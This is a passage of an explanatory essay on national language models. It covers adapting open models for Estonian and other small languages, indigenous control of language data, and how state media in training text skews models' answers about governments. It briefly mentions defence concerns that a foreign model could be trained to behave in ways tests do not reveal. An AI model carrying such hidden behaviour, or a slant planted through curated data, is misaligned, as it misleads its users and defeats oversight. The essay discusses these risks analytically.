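| Lithuanian | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Average of six languages | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.825 |

TildeOpen translates almost as well as GPT-4.1, especially when English is not the source language. But the researchers had tuned it for translation, whereas GPT-4.1 is a general model. They collected GPT-4.1's scores in July 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. A current frontier model would probably lead by more, particularly on tasks that require reasoning.

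Estonian users have also compared models' anonymous answers on a public website. In the resulting ranking of open models, Dorkin and colleagues' adapted Llama, with only 8 billion parameters, shared first place with four larger models, because the differences between them were within the margin of error. Its score was 1384, and that of DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, was 1457. If the site uses the usual scale for such rankings, the expected share of votes for DeepSeek-V3 in a direct comparison is

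$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1384 - 1457)/400}} \approx 0.60$$

Users would thus prefer the small Estonian model about four times in ten. That is a good result for its size, but the ranking excludes closed models, and its open models are no longer the newest.

Adapting an existing model is also far cheaper than starting from scratch. The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

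$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training TildeOpen, which has 30 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Training the adapted Llama on a further 48 billion tokens took an estimated 2.3 × 10²¹, less than 1% as many. Tilde used about 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $3 million before salaries, which a small country can afford, though perhaps not every year.

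The Estonian team also borrowed some of Meta's post-training. Meta publishes Llama both before and after it learns to follow instructions. Dorkin and colleagues subtracted the first set of parameters from the second and added half the difference to their own model:

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{Estonian}} + 0.5\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This raised the model's average on nine Estonian tests from 57.6 to 63.9, although Meta's instruction-following version of Llama scored only 51.0. It is unclear why this works so well, but following instructions may be largely the same skill in every language. Estonia's best small model therefore relies a good deal on weights that Meta, an American company, chose to publish.

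### Where a country still needs its own model

A hospital may be unable to send patient records to a foreign company, however good its model is. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025) describes how Halland, a Swedish hospital group, tested the Swedish model GPT-SW3 for summarising records, predicting complications and writing discharge messages. Markus Lingman, a senior physician there, values having complete control over the model. Armed forces also have reason to keep their questions private, because those questions reveal what they are planning.

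These uses require a model that runs on the hospital's or the army's own computers, and a foreign open-weight model can do that too. A national model is worth the extra cost if it writes the national language better, or if its users need to know what data it was trained on. This matters most in defence, where officers may worry that a foreign developer has trained the model to behave in ways that tests do not reveal. For summarising patient records, an adapted foreign model will often be enough, provided that clinicians check its work.

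Continuity is a further reason for a national model, since nobody can withdraw a model that a country has stored on its own servers, or raise its price. Its knowledge still goes out of date, so it works better as a fallback than as a replacement for frontier models. Schools and public offices could use the best available service and switch to the national model if the supplier dropped their language or a political dispute cut off access.

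A country can choose a different strategy for each kind of text. Laws, council minutes and old books can be open to everyone. Recent newspapers can go into a national model if their owners agree only to that, and medical records should stay in the hospital. These choices limit what developers abroad can do later. In January 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence*, which asked publishers, universities and companies for text and promised to use it only to strengthen Ukrainian AI. That promise may persuade more owners to contribute, but their text will not improve ChatGPT's Ukrainian. The national model will combine Ukrainian text with a foreign model, since the ministry plans to train it on top of Google's open-weight Gemma.

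### Communities that want their own say

A state may have the legal right to release a text in a minority language without being the right body to decide whether to release it. Norway and New Zealand spent decades suppressing the languages of their indigenous peoples, the Sámi and the Māori. Some speakers object to those governments, or foreign companies, now deciding what to do with recordings and texts in these languages.

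The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out an alternative. Authority to control is the most demanding of the four, because it gives a people rights over data about them as a group. Copyright and data-protection law mostly require consent from individuals. A storyteller can license a recording of a traditional story under copyright law, but if the story belongs to a whole community, collective consent requires the community to agree as well, through a body it recognises.

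Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, controls who can use its language data. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud, collected more than 300 hours of recordings and used them to build speech recognition. It has refused to sell the recordings, and its licence allows others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. The licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship, and under it Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it.

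Such a licence cannot also be open. It gives the community a veto but probably leaves frontier models worse at its language. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on who uses the models. Fluent speakers may hardly notice, but many people are learning Māori as adults, and a chatbot that teaches them unnatural phrases could affect how the next generation speaks. That risk could be a reason to share the recordings or to keep the language out of commercial chatbots altogether, and the decision seems to belong to the speakers.

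Te Hiku can control only material that is not already public. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.8% of the Māori pages in FineWeb2 came from public broadcasters, and developers can train on those pages regardless of what Te Hiku decides. But unpublished recordings are the hardest to replace, so a community that holds them has more bargaining power than Estonia has with its corpus, which was mostly crawled from the web.

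Norwegian politicians strongly support including the Sámi languages in the national models and in the negotiations over text. Brygfjeld worries that there is too little digital text for this, and for some Sámi languages not enough to train a model. The National Library of Norway already publishes some Sámi text from state websites. It could ask the Sámi Parliament, an elected body, before adding books or recordings, though the parliament may not represent every dialect or family. A community can also share a tool while keeping the data. The Sami Language Centre, for example, offers everyone a free speech recognition system for Northern Sámi.

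### The state's viewpoint in the data

A government that chooses a model's training text can also influence what the model says about that government. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026) by training Llama 2 further on Chinese news that the state had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no difference). Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text.

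Llama 2 had learned little Chinese, so a few thousand articles could change it more than they would change a frontier model. However, the researchers also found signs of the effect in commercial models. Nine annotators judged the Chinese answer to a political question more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That result is only a correlation, but the Llama 2 experiment suggests a mechanism. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media more often than older ones did.

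Small languages are more exposed to state media because they have less other text. Li and colleagues found that state-run or state-funded media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese ones. Most of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages came from government-controlled outlets. State funding alone does not make text one-sided, though. In Norwegian Nynorsk the share was 7.7%, all of it from an editorially independent broadcaster.

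Publishers' opt-outs can make the imbalance worse. Among state-media pages in English crawls, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers attribute the latest jump to independent outlets that blocked crawlers. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. All state media together make up only 0.19% of English pages, so the effect on English models may be small. If the independent press in a small country opts out and the ministries do not, official text will make up a much larger share of what remains.

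China has gone furthest in curating a national corpus. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Chinese Basic AI Corpus* dates the first version of the country's Chinese basic corpus to December 2023. That version had 50 billion tokens, and The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes it as officially approved and in line with government policy. The fourth version, released in September 2026, is 120 gigabytes. According to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026), an industry association produced it with companies such as Baidu and iFlytek, under the guidance of the internet regulator. Developers have to register and pass verification to get it. The association describes the data as trustworthy and strictly processed but does not list what the processing removed.

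A 2024 draft of China's standard for training data would require developers to filter out 29 kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and anything that harms the image of the state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025). Developers would need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they should update every week. Inspectors would read at least 4,000 samples, of which 96% must be free of such content. China issued the final version in April 2025, and it may differ from the draft.

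Democracies also make political choices about training data. In 2025 Ukraine's ministry published an interview with its minister under the headline "Ukraine's LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". Tilde removed about 5% of its Russian documents by cutting groups of documents whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. It did so because Russian law punishes dissent on some of these subjects, which makes what is published about them one-sided. Bergmanis and colleagues explain the method and acknowledge that it may also have removed genuine Russian debate. Readers can therefore judge Tilde's choice, which they cannot do with the Chinese corpus.

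An institute that wants people to trust its corpus should publish its sources, its filters and a list of what it left out. A record for inspectors is not enough, since even the Chinese draft requires developers to log where each document came from. A library or language institute should choose the text, not the ministry that pays for it. The corpus also needs contributors who disagree with one another. Parliamentary debates help because they include the opposition, but they cannot replace newspapers, text from minority organisations and ordinary people's writing.

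Outsiders can then check the result by repeating Waight and colleagues' experiment. They would train a small open-weight model on samples of the corpus and compare its answers about the government before and after training, using ordinary web text in the same language as a control. If a few thousand documents are enough to show a difference, as they were for Llama 2, a university could afford to run this test on every new version of the corpus.
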